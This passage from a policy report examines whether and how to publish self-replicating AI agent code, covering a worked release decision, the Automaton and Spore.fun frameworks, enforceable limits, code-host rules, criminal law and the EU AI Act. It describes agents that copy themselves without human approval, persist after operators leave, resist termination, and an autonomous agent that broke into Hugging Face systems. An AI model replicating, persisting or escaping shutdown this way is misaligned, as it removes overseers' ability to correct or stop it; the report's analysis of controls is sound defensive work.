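"Defensive" also needs a clear definition. One of the project's grants was a partnership with Canada's defence research agency, and military applicants could reasonably describe almost any work on worms as defensive. Guan and colleagues want the field to agree on standards for redaction and access, and suggest borrowing from biosecurity, where reviewers already assess research that could help someone cause harm. Writing clear rules before the first application arrives would be fairer than deciding case by case.

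Vetting should cover containment as well as identity and purpose, because an honest researcher with a badly isolated network could still let the worm escape. Anyone who receives a copy should have to answer the same containment questions that a reviewer would ask the original author.

### A worked release decision

Suppose a university group has built an agent that copied itself between eight computers in its own laboratory. Nothing escaped, and the group has reported its findings to the national response team. Four people spent seven months on the software. With the same model and computers, the group's framework produced a working copy in 12 of 20 runs, while an ordinary public framework did so in 1 of 20.

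The group makes a separate decision about each part of the work.

| Part | Who gains if it is public | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Network owners, policymakers and other researchers; attackers learn little beyond what earlier papers told them | Open |
| Detection signs | Defenders, but also attackers who want to avoid detection | Delayed by 45 days |
| Test environment | Laboratories that want to compare defences; attackers gain little | Open |
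| Full logs | People checking that the agent worked unaided, and people trying to rebuild it | Vetted |
| Agent code | A few people checking the results, and many who could not have built it | Withheld |

The published results should include the failed runs and the comparison with the public framework. Without the comparison, readers could not tell whether the danger came from the group's code or from a model that anyone can download. Attackers would learn from the comparison that a better framework helps, but they can already learn that from the Toronto paper.

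The group gives the detection signs to the response team and a few security companies first, so that they can start looking before attackers learn what the signs are. Some signs would lose little value once public, because a worm that carries a large model can't easily avoid moving large files. Others may be specific to this agent. The group should say which those are, or defenders may rely on a sign that the next worm won't produce.

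The test environment contains the vulnerable machines but not the agent. Practice networks with deliberate flaws are already public, so releasing another gives attackers little help. Before publishing it, the group has to remove real passwords and anything that describes the university's own network.

A full log records the agent's instructions and everything it did, so publishing it would reveal much of the code. The group instead publishes a table of every run's length and outcome, and lets three outside reviewers read the complete logs. Palisade's decision to publish its logs was at least consistent, since it had already published the prompts and scripts.

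The group keeps the agent code private, though the three reviewers may visit and run it on machines they have prepared themselves. The main reason is that the code raises the number of successes from 1 to 12, turning a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. It would also save a competent stranger most of the work that took four people seven months.

If the public framework had succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, the case for withholding the code would have been much weaker. Twenty runs are too few to rule out a moderate difference, so the group should do more runs before relying on that result. It should also repeat the comparison every six months with newer models and reconsider publishing the code if the gap closes.

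Finally, the group has to check everything it plans to publish together, because details that look harmless separately may reveal the design when combined. It could ask a good programmer from outside the project to try to rebuild the agent inside the contained laboratory, using only the public material and an AI coding assistant. If the programmer succeeds within a week, the group should either cut more or admit that withholding the code protects very little.

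## Open frameworks built to earn money, persist and copy themselves

Some developers publish self-copying agents in full because copying is the product. An agent rents a server, tries to earn enough to pay for it, and spends any surplus on starting another agent. It doesn't break into anything. It is too late to redact code that is already public. The harder questions are whether the limits in the code still work after someone else edits it, and who can stop a copy that nobody is looking after.

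### Automaton

Sigil Wen, an entrepreneur, announced Automaton on 17 February 2026. CryptoRank reported his claim to have built the first AI that could support itself, improve itself and replicate without a human. His project, Conway Research, published the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Wen called this the start of "Web 4.0". Reilly (2026) complains in *Web4* that industry and the press have used the term without a technical definition or a testable claim.

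The README (the introductory file) of Conway Research's *Automaton* describes how the agent should work. When it first starts, it creates a cryptocurrency wallet, a set of secret keys that let the holder spend the money. It then uses the wallet to register with Conway Cloud, a hosting service that requires no human account, and begins carrying out an instruction written by the person who launched it. It pays for servers and model use in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value. The seller quotes a price, the agent signs a payment without any person approving the purchase, and the seller checks the payment and delivers.

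The agent's behaviour depends on its balance. With enough money, it uses a leading model. When funds run low, it switches to a cheaper one and drops less urgent tasks. If the balance falls further, it does as little as possible while "seeking any path to revenue", and at zero it stops.

A successful agent can start a copy of itself, or child. It rents a new server, puts money in the child's own wallet and writes the child's first instruction. The child has its own identity, can exchange messages with its parent, and inherits three "immutable" laws. The README doesn't mention a person approving the copy.

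The first law forbids harming people, including financially, and takes priority over the agent's survival. The second requires the agent to support itself through honest work. The third forbids deception but adds that the agent owes "nothing to strangers". The laws are sensible as instructions, but they work badly with the rest of the design. An agent has the strongest incentive to break them when it is short of money, which is also when the framework gives it a weaker model to interpret them. The third law is also a problem because the person who most needs an agent to stop will often be a stranger it has harmed.

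### What the running copies did

Most of the evidence comes from Wen. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), he said that thousands of automatons were checking GitHub for new versions and deciding whether to upgrade. He also said that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that the credits ran out within minutes, and that he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. He was vague about which agents made money, saying that a profitable one would not advertise its method.

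These figures show heavy spending, but not how much of the money agents had earned. Nobody seems to have published an independent count of working copies or children. Interest in the code was considerable at first. About three months after the project began, SourcePulse's *automaton* page listed 4,524 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users). Only 214 came from the latest 30 days, and the developers had not changed the code for a month.

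Similar experiments suggest that most such agents run out of money. A project called OpenLife gave an agent $600 in March 2026. *What Happens When You Give an AI Agent Freedom and $600*, posted under the agent's name, sami openlife, describes its first week. The software woke the agent every five minutes, or 288 times a day, to look for tasks when there were none, and this used up 85% of its early budget. According to Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, five of the six agents in the experiment ran out of money and this one kept going. *The Graveyard*, by build or die, lists 66 stopped agents, including some that their users ended, on a hosting site where agents stop when a deposit runs out. One had spent 60 cycles writing the date to a file and reading it back.

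*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for such agents to last without a sponsor. Their expected income must cover the cost of model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts, and they must start new copies faster than people take copies down.

The evidence on the first condition is thin. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a low-cost model that reportedly runs for about a dollar an hour. Running that model for a week would cost $168, leaving about $32 for servers and mistakes. They also cite a 2025 test in which agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is probably out of date, but competition between agents could lower what the work pays.

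The two conditions interact. Suppose an agent earns $2 a day after expenses and a new copy costs $100 to start, so it can afford one every 50 days. If hosts remove agents after 30 days on average, each agent starts 0.6 copies before it is removed, and the population shrinks. At $5 a day, it can afford a copy every 20 days, or 1.5 in 30 days, and the population grows unless hosts reduce the average time to removal below 20 days. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that nobody adds money to the wallet, but it shows that hosts can prevent growth without catching every copy.

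Fraud could change whether agents earn enough to support themselves. The Hyperdimensional essay *On the Loose* predicts that competition will push down the price of honest online work and that many self-supporting agents will turn to crime because it pays better.

### Spore.fun

Spore.fun launched in December 2024, more than a year before Automaton. The team behind Phala Network, which rents out computing power, built it as an experiment in evolution. Each agent issued its own meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly to speculate, and paid for computing with the proceeds. An agent whose coin reached a total market value of $500,000 could create offspring with random changes to settings such as how often they posted. An agent that didn't reach the target within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to delete itself.

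For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project for four months, collected 17,214 posts by the original agent and interviewed the developers. They counted two agents in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth, so the average number of offspring per agent fell from three in the second generation to about 0.7 in the third and 0.25 in the fourth. By 18 May 2025 only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

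The agents mostly failed because of other people on the internet. Traders watched the wallets that paid for new launches and bought up each coin as it appeared, which left the new agent without buyers. To prevent this, the developers changed the launch process twice. Trolls also repeated an insult until it filled an agent's stored memory and the agent began using it.

This population of agents stopped without anyone ordering it to, which is mildly reassuring, but that depended on the market for meme coins cooling. Success was judged only by a coin's price, so the rules rewarded attention rather than useful work, and the people who bought the coins took the losses. A forum post, *Ode to Tunnel Vision*, cites a combined market value of $10 billion for blockchain-based agents in December 2024 and complains that hardly anyone objected. That figure measures what speculators would pay for the coins,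 not what the agents earned.

Accounts of Spore.fun disagree about whether its developers could stop an agent. The 2025 study describes a "kill switch" that let them end any agent at will. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) write that even the original developers could not terminate an agent after launch, and they don't explain the change. The 2025 study included interviews and is probably the better evidence of how the system ran then. A reviewer facing a similar claim should ask to see somebody stop a running copy.

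### Buterin's reply and Wen's defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain on which Automaton's wallets are based, replied to Wen two days after the launch, "Bro, this is wrong." His main objection, reported in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, was that Automaton lengthened the "feedback distance" between humans and AI. The longer an agent runs before a person judges its work, the further it can drift from what people want. He argued that this mostly produces worthless content today, but that with much more powerful AI it would raise the risk of an outcome people could not reverse.

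He also disputed the word "sovereign". EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* explains that an agent with a wallet still depends on the company that supplies its model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) likewise states that a wallet automates payments but doesn't stop an administrator from shutting down the server.

Buterin may be right on both points, but fixing the second problem would make the first worse. An agent that didn't depend on any model company or host would be closer to what Wen advertised, but also much harder to correct.

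Others doubted that Automaton worked well enough to matter. In Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026), Denis Romanovskiy, chief AI officer of the software company Softswiss, is quoted as thinking that weak planning and memory still prevented reliable unsupervised operation. Wu Shuo Blockchain also wanted an independent audit of the wallet permissions and the limits on self-modification and copying.

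Wen defended the release by arguing that people will build such agents anyway, so it is safer to build them where everyone can watch. The open code let critics read the laws and payment rules for themselves, but they could learn very little from it about what the copies were doing. Conway Cloud was in a position to report how many agents it hosted, how many were children and how many complaints it received. A developer who defends a release by appealing to visibility should publish at least those numbers.

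### Study, resilience and users' autonomy

The research case for open projects comes from artificial life, a field that studies lifelike behaviour in software. Tierra, the simulated world in which Tom Ray bred self-copying programs, produced new forms for a while and then stalled. Some researchers think lasting novelty needs an environment that outside forces keep changing. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) values Spore.fun because markets, online attention and other agents gave it such an environment instead of a benchmark chosen in advance.

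On Spore.fun, two agents with identical code gave opposite answers when a developer proposed adding human contributions to their offspring, apparently because they had stored different conversations. In their 2025 case study, Hu and Rong conclude that five generations did not achieve open-ended evolution, and they consider the ethics of experimenting on a live market unresolved.

Researchers can do some of this work without real money. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) reports a 2022 trial of self-copying blockchain programs on a test network, where the currency has no value. Its authors intended to move to the main network. A test network can't reproduce the behavior of greedy traders, but it is good for testing whether the copying and the stop command work.

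Resilience is a reasonable aim too, since people want the services they rely on to survive a server failure. P2P Foundation's *Sovereignty in Machine Intelligence* reports a developer's claim that an agent called Navir redeploys itself whenever one of its servers fails. But companies already restart ordinary software on new machines automatically, within an account they control and can close, so resilience alone doesn't justify copies that nobody owns.

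The autonomy argument is stronger. Somebody who lives under a hostile government, or who doesn't trust a large company with private messages, has good reason to want an agent that no platform can switch off. Open frameworks, open-weight models and cryptocurrency payments help make such an agent possible. But the argument supports the user's control over the agent, and an agent that starts other agents without asking reduces that control.

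### Which limits survive a fork

Automaton's laws are immutable only in the sense that the agent is not supposed to edit them, and anyone who forks the project can edit them or anything else in it.

| Limit | What makes it work | After someone edits a fork |
|---|---|---|
| Three laws | The model follows its instructions | Gone if the editor deletes them |
| Protected files, change log, limits on self-editing | Framework code | Gone if the editor removes the checks |
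| Stop at zero balance | Framework code and unpaid bills | The host can still close an unpaid account |
| Closure by Conway Cloud | The hosting service | Works only on copies hosted there |
| Refusal by a model company | The company's servers | Works only on copies that use its model |
| Blockchain registration | Framework code and a public record | Old entries remain, but new copies need not register |

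As with containment during tests, the limits that survive are on computers that the person editing the code doesn't control.

Running out of money is the most robust of Automaton's limits because it works whether or not the model follows its instructions. But it is poorly targeted, since it stops an agent that writes unpopular software and lets a successful fraud continue. A sponsor can also defeat it by sending money, as Wen may in effect have done when he bought credits for other people's agents.

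An audit of the official version would still be useful, since most people probably run software unmodified. But a host would learn nothing about forks from it, and forks appear quickly. One derivative, *ConShell V2*, already combines Automaton's survival rules with OpenClaw.

### When the operator has left

In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) distinguish two problems that a missing operator can cause. In an "accountability gap", nobody can find a responsible person. In an "incapacitation gap", the authorities have found the person, but that person can't change or stop the system. Better records help only with the accountability gap.

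Their example of the second is Tornado Cash, a service on Ethereum that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison, and the program kept running. The comparison slightly overstates how hard most agents would be to stop. Tornado Cash runs on the blockchain itself, which thousands of computers maintain, whereas an agent needs a model and a server that somebody has to keep providing.

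*AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards, finds that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents. Qu and colleagues consider giving an agent a limited legal identity, so that a court could fine it or require it to carry insurance, but they warn that people could use this identity to escape blame. They prefer letting authorities freeze an agent's funds while holding liable those who helped launch it or profited from it. Freezing is more practical with stablecoins than with most other cryptocurrencies, because stablecoin issuers can generally block specific wallets.

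A fair starting rule would make the person who launches the first copy responsible for all its descendants, even abandoned ones, until another named person accepts responsibility for them. A framework's author would normally have less responsibility, since the author doesn't choose who runs it. But Conway Research, unlike most authors, also provides the hosting, so it can stop many of the copies and should have to do so when they cause harm.

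In some cases, no rule about operators will work. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) looks at agents whose operators have died. The Hyperdimensional essay describes its author's meetings with people, some of them well funded, who intend to release swarms of unowned agents. Liability won't deter someone who hopes to stay anonymous, so the remaining protection has to come from the companies that supply computing, models and payments.

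### Limits that a release could carry

Six limits could become norms for releasing this kind of code. They differ mainly in who can make them stick.

| Limit | Who can enforce it | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Replication off by default | The author, in the official version only | Changing one setting |
| Cap on copies | The host or model company, for each account | Large experiments need approval |
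| Expiry unless renewed | The host, or whoever issues the agent's credentials | A useful service stops if its operator forgets or falls ill |
| Named operator | Hosts, model companies and online platforms | Less anonymity, which can be dangerous for some people |
| Agent identifier | Anyone who deals with the agent | Fees, privacy risks and repeated registration |
| Stop orders | Hosts, on a court's order or under their own terms | Wrongful shutdowns, so users need a way to appeal |

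Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for defaults or caps in these frameworks. ConShell's developers come closest to proposing defaults, since they plan to leave "governed" replication until the fifth of six stages. Defaults matter because people rarely change them, as happened with OpenClaw's optional sandbox. Shipping the code with copying switched off would probably prevent most accidental copies with little inconvenience to anyone, though a determined user could switch it on.

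A cap written into each copy would fail the way the Xerox worm's size limit did. The cap would work better in a shared wallet, which Qu and colleagues discuss as a business model. Every copy draws on one wallet that the developer set up, and the developer can halt them all by withdrawing the money. If the wallet holds $100 and each copy costs $5 a day, the money will run one copy for 20 days or 20 copies for one day. Earnings would refill the wallet, so the operator also needs a daily spending limit that the agents can't change. Automaton instead gives each child an independent wallet, which leaves the operator with the least control.

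*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends credentials that expire and that an agent can't transfer. It also recommends that organisations decide what happens when an agent outlasts the session in which a user authorised it. The ban on transfers may matter more than the time limit. If an agent can't pass its credentials to its copies, each copy needs fresh authorisation, which gives a person a chance to refuse.

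With a 30-day renewal period, an agent whose operator disappears at a random moment keeps running for 15 more days on average and 30 at most. Weekly renewal cuts the average to three and a half days but requires about 52 renewals a year instead of 12. Monthly renewal seems tolerable for a single agent on an ordinary server, but a period of a week or less would be safer for one that can copy itself.

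*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes several tools that people often confuse. Identity binding verifies a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions. Certification gives assurance about how an agent behaves. An agent ID holds information about one running copy of an agent. Automaton's blockchain registration partly serves as an agent ID, because it shows that the same wallet is behind two transactions, but it doesn't reveal who launched the agent.

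An agent can be bound to a person without making the person's name public. Chan and colleagues suggest that the record could show the name only to authorised parties, for example for legal action, or could confirm only that a real person is responsible. This would reduce the harm to people with good reasons for privacy, provided they can trust whoever holds the names.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) goes further and ties a biometrically verified operator to the exact program. A fork with its safeguards removed would no longer match the original record. The method suits a fixed program much better than Automaton, which is meant to edit its own code and would need a new record after each change. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) similarly proposes an ownership chain that connects every agent to a responsible person. The Hyperdimensional essay would allow lawful agents with no human owner, but would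 blacklist criminal ones and freeze their assets. It argues that a complete ban would push unowned agents into crime, as prohibition did with the drug trade.

That argument assumes unowned agents will exist in large numbers whatever anyone does. Even if they do, blacklisting is weak when new identities are free. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent can misbehave and return under another name, and that self-hosted agents have no issuer to give them a verified one. Adding an identifier to the code only helps if hosts and other services turn away agents without one. X, for instance, requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools, which gave X a means of controlling Spore.fun's agents that the blockchain lacked. Conway Cloud, by contrast, advertises that no human needs an account.

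Hosts can enforce **stop orders** against any fork they run, whatever its code contains. Qu and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual patterns in how agents buy computing, which could alert a host before anyone complains. Large customers start and stop thousands of servers automatically, so a host that acted on such patterns alone would interrupt a lot of normal work. Warning the named operator first and allowing a short time to reply would avoid most of those interruptions.

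Sealed hardware makes stop orders harder to carry out, because a machine's owner may not know which machine holds the agent named in an order. Spore.fun ran its agents in trusted execution environments, protected parts of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The owner can still turn off the machine or refuse the next payment. A marketplace for sealed computing could therefore honour stop orders if it kept a record linking each job to an agent identifier. Without that record, a host could stop a particular agent only by guessing or by shutting down other customers as well.

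## What code hosts, company policies and the law allow

A code host's rules tend to matter before the law does, because a host can remove a project within hours, while a court or regulator usually takes months. Those rules and most criminal laws are far more lenient about publishing code than about running it on other people's machines.

### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

GitHub's removal of exploit code in March 2021 was especially contentious because the code targeted software made by Microsoft, which owns GitHub. On 2 March, Microsoft announced that a Chinese hacking group was exploiting four flaws in its Exchange email software. Eight days later, the independent researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof of concept on GitHub that combined two of the flaws, and GitHub removed it within hours. Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on GitHub* quotes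 GitHub's explanation that the code was for a recently disclosed flaw "that is being actively exploited". Hackers had already broken into at least 30,000 servers in the United States.

Jang accepted the removal. He told Vice that he had wanted to warn people to patch, and that his code needed some changes before it would work. Three other researchers got it working with adjustments, so the need for changes would probably have stopped novices but not competent programmers.

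Some in the industry objected when GitHub removed a researcher's exploit for Microsoft's Exchange Server. In CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, made the familiar argument that public attack code pushes organisations to patch. Other analysts replied that some small organisations can't patch quickly. Critics also suspected GitHub of protecting Microsoft, its owner, because similar exploits for other companies' products were still online. But SecurityWeek reported that GitHub had removed some of those too, which weakens the accusation without disproving it.

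GitHub then tried to write a clearer rule. In *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021), it opened a month of public comment on a draft that banned malware and exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks". This wording left it unclear whether posting an exploit for research would count as support if a stranger was using the same flaw in an attack at the time.

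The final version was friendlier to researchers. In *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), GitHub explicitly permitted dual-use material, which is useful for both research and attacks, and said it would assume good intentions. It banned using its platform in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as downtime or data loss, and gave users a right to appeal.

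Jang's code would have been more likely to stay on GitHub under this rule, because GitHub now restricts dual-use material only when people are abusing the material itself very widely. In March 2021 there was plenty of evidence that hackers were exploiting the Exchange flaws, but GitHub did not say that any of them had used Jang's program.

### What the hosts allow now

| Host | Self-copying research code | Copies and forks | Challenging a removal |
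|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Generally allowed | GitHub restricts the copy involved in an attack, not every copy | Appeal to GitHub |
| npm | GitHub considers npm a place for installing code, not for research | Each package needs its own removal | Appeal to GitHub |
| PyPI | The malware ban extends to research content | Each package needs its own removal | PyPI doesn't reverse its decisions |
| Hugging Face | A ban on malicious code has no stated research exception | Closing an account doesn't delete other users' copies | Complaint to the company or an outside dispute body |

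Under its *Active Malware or Exploits* policy, when many attackers are abusing a research project, GitHub usually hides the project from people who aren't logged in and removes it only as a last resort. It keeps restrictions temporary where possible and doesn't aim to purge every copy. GitHub also recommends, but doesn't require, that authors label harmful content clearly and give a contact for complaints.

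A documented research repository like Palisade's is well within these rules. So is Automaton, because publishing a framework isn't an attack, even if some of its users later commit one. A running agent, however, could break GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies*, which forbid fake accounts, cryptocurrency mining, excessive automated activity and the use of GitHub's servers to break into anything. An agent that opened many accounts to store copies of itself would probably violate these policies even if it attacked no one.

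Forks are the weak point in GitHub's enforcement. If somebody removes the safeguards from a research project and uses the result in attacks, GitHub can restrict that fork while leaving the original alone. This is fair to the original author, but GitHub then has to find each harmful fork separately. GitHub removed the Shai-Hulud code, which its posters had openly offered for attacks, but multiple forks also appeared, according to SecurityWeek's *TeamPCP Ups the Game, Releases Shai-Hulud Worm’s Source Code*.

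GitHub has a separate rule for AI tools, but it covers abusive media such as sexual images made without consent. In *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), GitHub modeled the rule on its security research policy. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* lists configuration, marketing, documentation and the support maintainers provide as factors in judging a project. These would be sensible things to check in a self-copying agent too. A framework that comes with copying switched off and instructions for containing it is quite different from the same code advertised as impossible to stop.

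Package registries are stricter, with good reason. People read code on GitHub before deciding whether to run it, but a registry such as npm or PyPI (Python's main package collection) delivers code to be installed, often automatically because another program needs it, so a worm in a registry is much closer to running. PyPI's *Acceptable Use Policy* borrows GitHub's ban on supporting attacks but extends it to material for security research. One sentence still appears to exempt dual-use projects, while the next includes them. An author would be unwise to rely on this ambiguity, because PyPI also states that its enforcement decisions are permanent.

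Hugging Face is the main host for model weights. Its policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, bans content that tries to "transmit or generate malicious code". Read literally, this would cover almost every capable coding model on the site, including the Qwen models that Palisade used, so Hugging Face must be applying it selectively. The ban would be easier to apply to self-copying agent code than to a general-purpose model. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) also lets the company remove any content it finds concerning. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* lists the ways to contest a decision, including through certified dispute bodies outside the company.

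Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository with the ordinary button opens a public discussion, which could draw attention to a working worm before anyone removes it. A private message to the company's security team would be safer.

In July 2026 an autonomous agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure and took thousands of separate actions over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attacker's framework appeared to be built on one made for security research. The company did not name that framework or say whether it was public, so the incident is weak evidence about the effect of publishing such code. The incident also shows that restrictions can hinder defenders. When the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked them, and they had to use the open-weight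 GLM-5.2 instead.

Authors can also publish elsewhere after a ban. In 2026 GitHub banned the researcher Nightmare-Eclipse, who had published exploits for unpatched Windows flaws. GitHub had given no reason when Tom's Hardware published *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits*, and the ban revived an old suspicion about GitHub's owner, Microsoft. The researcher moved to a rival host, GitLab, which also banned them within days. Notebookcheck's *Nightmare Eclipse banned from GitHub and GitLab, vows July 14 attack* (2026) reports that the researcher then continued on a personal blog and threatened another release.

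Microsoft had also threatened legal action, but it withdrew the threat in June after security professionals protested, the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *微软让步，撤回对白帽黑客的法律威胁* (2026). Two bans had made the code harder to find by chance but had not stopped the researcher from publishing, and they may have made the researcher, who was already angry, angrier.

### Publishing and running under criminal law

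Most countries make it a crime to run a worm on other people's computers, but whether publishing one is a crime depends on the country and, nearly everywhere, on what the author intended or believed.

| Law | What it covers | State of mind required | Protection for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Unauthorised access and damage | Intent to gain access, or intent to cause damage by sending code | Justice Department policy on charging |
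| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Making, adapting, supplying or obtaining tools for computer crime | Intent that someone commit an offence; for supply, believing it likely is enough | Guidance to prosecutors |
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Making or distributing programs designed mainly for computer crime | Intent that someone use them for such a crime | Express exclusion for authorised testing and protection |
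| Japan's Penal Code, Article 168-2 | Creating or supplying a virus | Purpose of having it run on other people's computers against their wishes | Exception for legitimate grounds |

**United States.** Robert Morris was convicted of releasing a worm under an early version of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which applied to anyone who intentionally entered certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he meant to do damage, but in *United States v. Morris* the Second Circuit held that they only had to prove he meant to gain access. He also argued that he had permission to use some of the computers. The court rejected this because he had used ordinary mail and lookup programs in ways unrelated to their purpose, and had designed the worm to reach computers where he had no account. He was sentenced to three years'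 probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Congress has since rewritten that part of the Act. One offence now covers people who knowingly send code and intentionally cause damage without authorisation. Others cover people who intentionally enter a computer without permission and then cause damage, whether recklessly or by accident. Someone who releases a benign worm would still risk conviction, because they meant the worm to enter strangers' machines and a helpful motive is no defence. A researcher whose copies escaped from a sealed test would have a better defence than Morris did, because they never intended to enter anyone else's computer.

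The Act has no general offence of publishing malicious code. To convict a publisher, prosecutors would normally have to show that the publisher conspired with an attacker or deliberately helped one. Years before he stopped WannaCry, the researcher Marcus Hutchins helped write Kronos, a program for stealing bank logins, which a partner sold to criminals. He pleaded guilty to two charges in 2019, and the judge sentenced him to time served. The case shows that an author can be liable without carrying out an attack, although selling a tool to known criminals is very different from posting research code with a paper.

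In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to improve security. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and a later administration can change it.

**United Kingdom.** Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act is the riskiest of the four for someone who publishes openly. Making a program is an offence only if the maker intends it to be used for a computer crime, but supplying it can be an offence if the supplier believes such use is likely. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

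Someone who posts a working worm on a public site may find it hard to deny believing that it was likely to be used in a crime, particularly after writing a paper that warns about criminals. In its guidance, the Crown Prosecution Service has told prosecutors to consider whether a program has legitimate uses, and whether its author sent it to a closed, vetted group of professionals or posted it for everyone. Limiting access to vetted people can therefore reduce the author's legal risk as well as the risk to others. The Computer Misuse Act as passed had no specific defence for security research, though the security minister said in December 2025 that the government was looking at adding one.

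The **Budapest Convention**, a treaty the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, has about 80 member countries. It binds governments, which must pass their own laws, so nobody can be prosecuted directly under its Article 6. For an offence involving a program under that article, the program must be designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, and the person must intend that someone use it that way. Under its terms, countries should not read the article as punishing work done for authorised testing or protection.

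A research worm might well meet the first condition, because it breaks into computers. Its author would then depend on the second. Records made during the research, such as a containment plan and correspondence with a national response team, would be much better evidence of intent than a disclaimer added on the day of release.

In 2011 Japan made it an offence to create or supply a program that makes other people's computers do things those people don't intend. The law applies only if the author has no legitimate grounds and means the program to run on those computers. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Unlike the American law, the Japanese law can apply before the program has reached anyone's computer. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a man a suspended three-year sentence for creating ransomware with the help of generative AI, although the police had found no victims.

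In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court acquitted a web designer whose site had used visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The judges agreed that visitors would not have expected this, but they did not think it harmful enough to be improper. That reasoning is unlikely to protect someone who releases a worm that takes over whole machines. A researcher who ran one only on the laboratory's own machines should be legally safe, because the program was never meant for anyone else's computer.

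None of these laws was written for an agent that rents its own servers. If the agent uses an authorised account and pays its bills, it hasn't gained unauthorised access to anything. Prosecutors would have to look for a crime in what the copies did, such as fraud, and show that a particular person intended it. That will be difficult when the person who launched the first copy has lost track of the later ones.

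### Code as speech

American authors have additional protection because US courts treat source code as a form of speech. Three cases from around 2000 established this, with important limits.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the US government classified such programs with weapons and required an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that source code can express ideas and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful restraint on publication. The court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein* is often quoted, but it isn't binding because the opinion was withdrawn.

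Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption programs for his course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that code also has practical effects, and that a court may weigh the government's interest in controlling them.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued the magazine *2600* for posting a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech, but upheld an order that barred the magazine from posting it or linking to it. The judges reasoned that the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. They were also influenced by how little a person had to do between obtaining the program and causing harm.

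That reasoning would count heavily against self-propagating code, which needs less human involvement than almost any other program. An American court would probably strike down a law requiring a licence for all agent software, but a narrow ban on distributing working worms would have a reasonable chance of surviving. A paper explaining how a worm behaves would have much stronger protection than the worm. This distinction is roughly the one that redacted publication makes, although the reasoning comes from a case about DVDs.

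### European rules on AI and software products

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, doesn't ban self-replicating AI or publishing code for it. Most of the relevant duties fall on companies that supply general-purpose models. Companies that release open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork, but they lose the exemption if the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

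Recital 110 of the EU AI Act lists models that make copies of themselves among the possible systemic risks. Recitals help people interpret the Act but create no duties of their own. The Act itself requires suppliers of the most powerful models to evaluate and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which many of the large companies have signed, gives more detail and covers loss of control over a model.

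An independent author's agent framework is not a model, so these duties don't apply to it. It might count as an AI system, but the Act exempts most free and open-source systems unless they have a high-risk or prohibited use or fall under certain transparency rules. It also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A developer who makes money from the software may lose the open-source exemption. Conway Research gives Automaton away but sells hosting for it, so its position is less clear than a university laboratory's.

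The size threshold is also poorly matched to the evidence about worms, because small open-weight models were enough for both the Toronto and Palisade experiments. European regulators can question the developer of a very large model about self-replication, but there is little they can ask someone who turns a small model into a worm.

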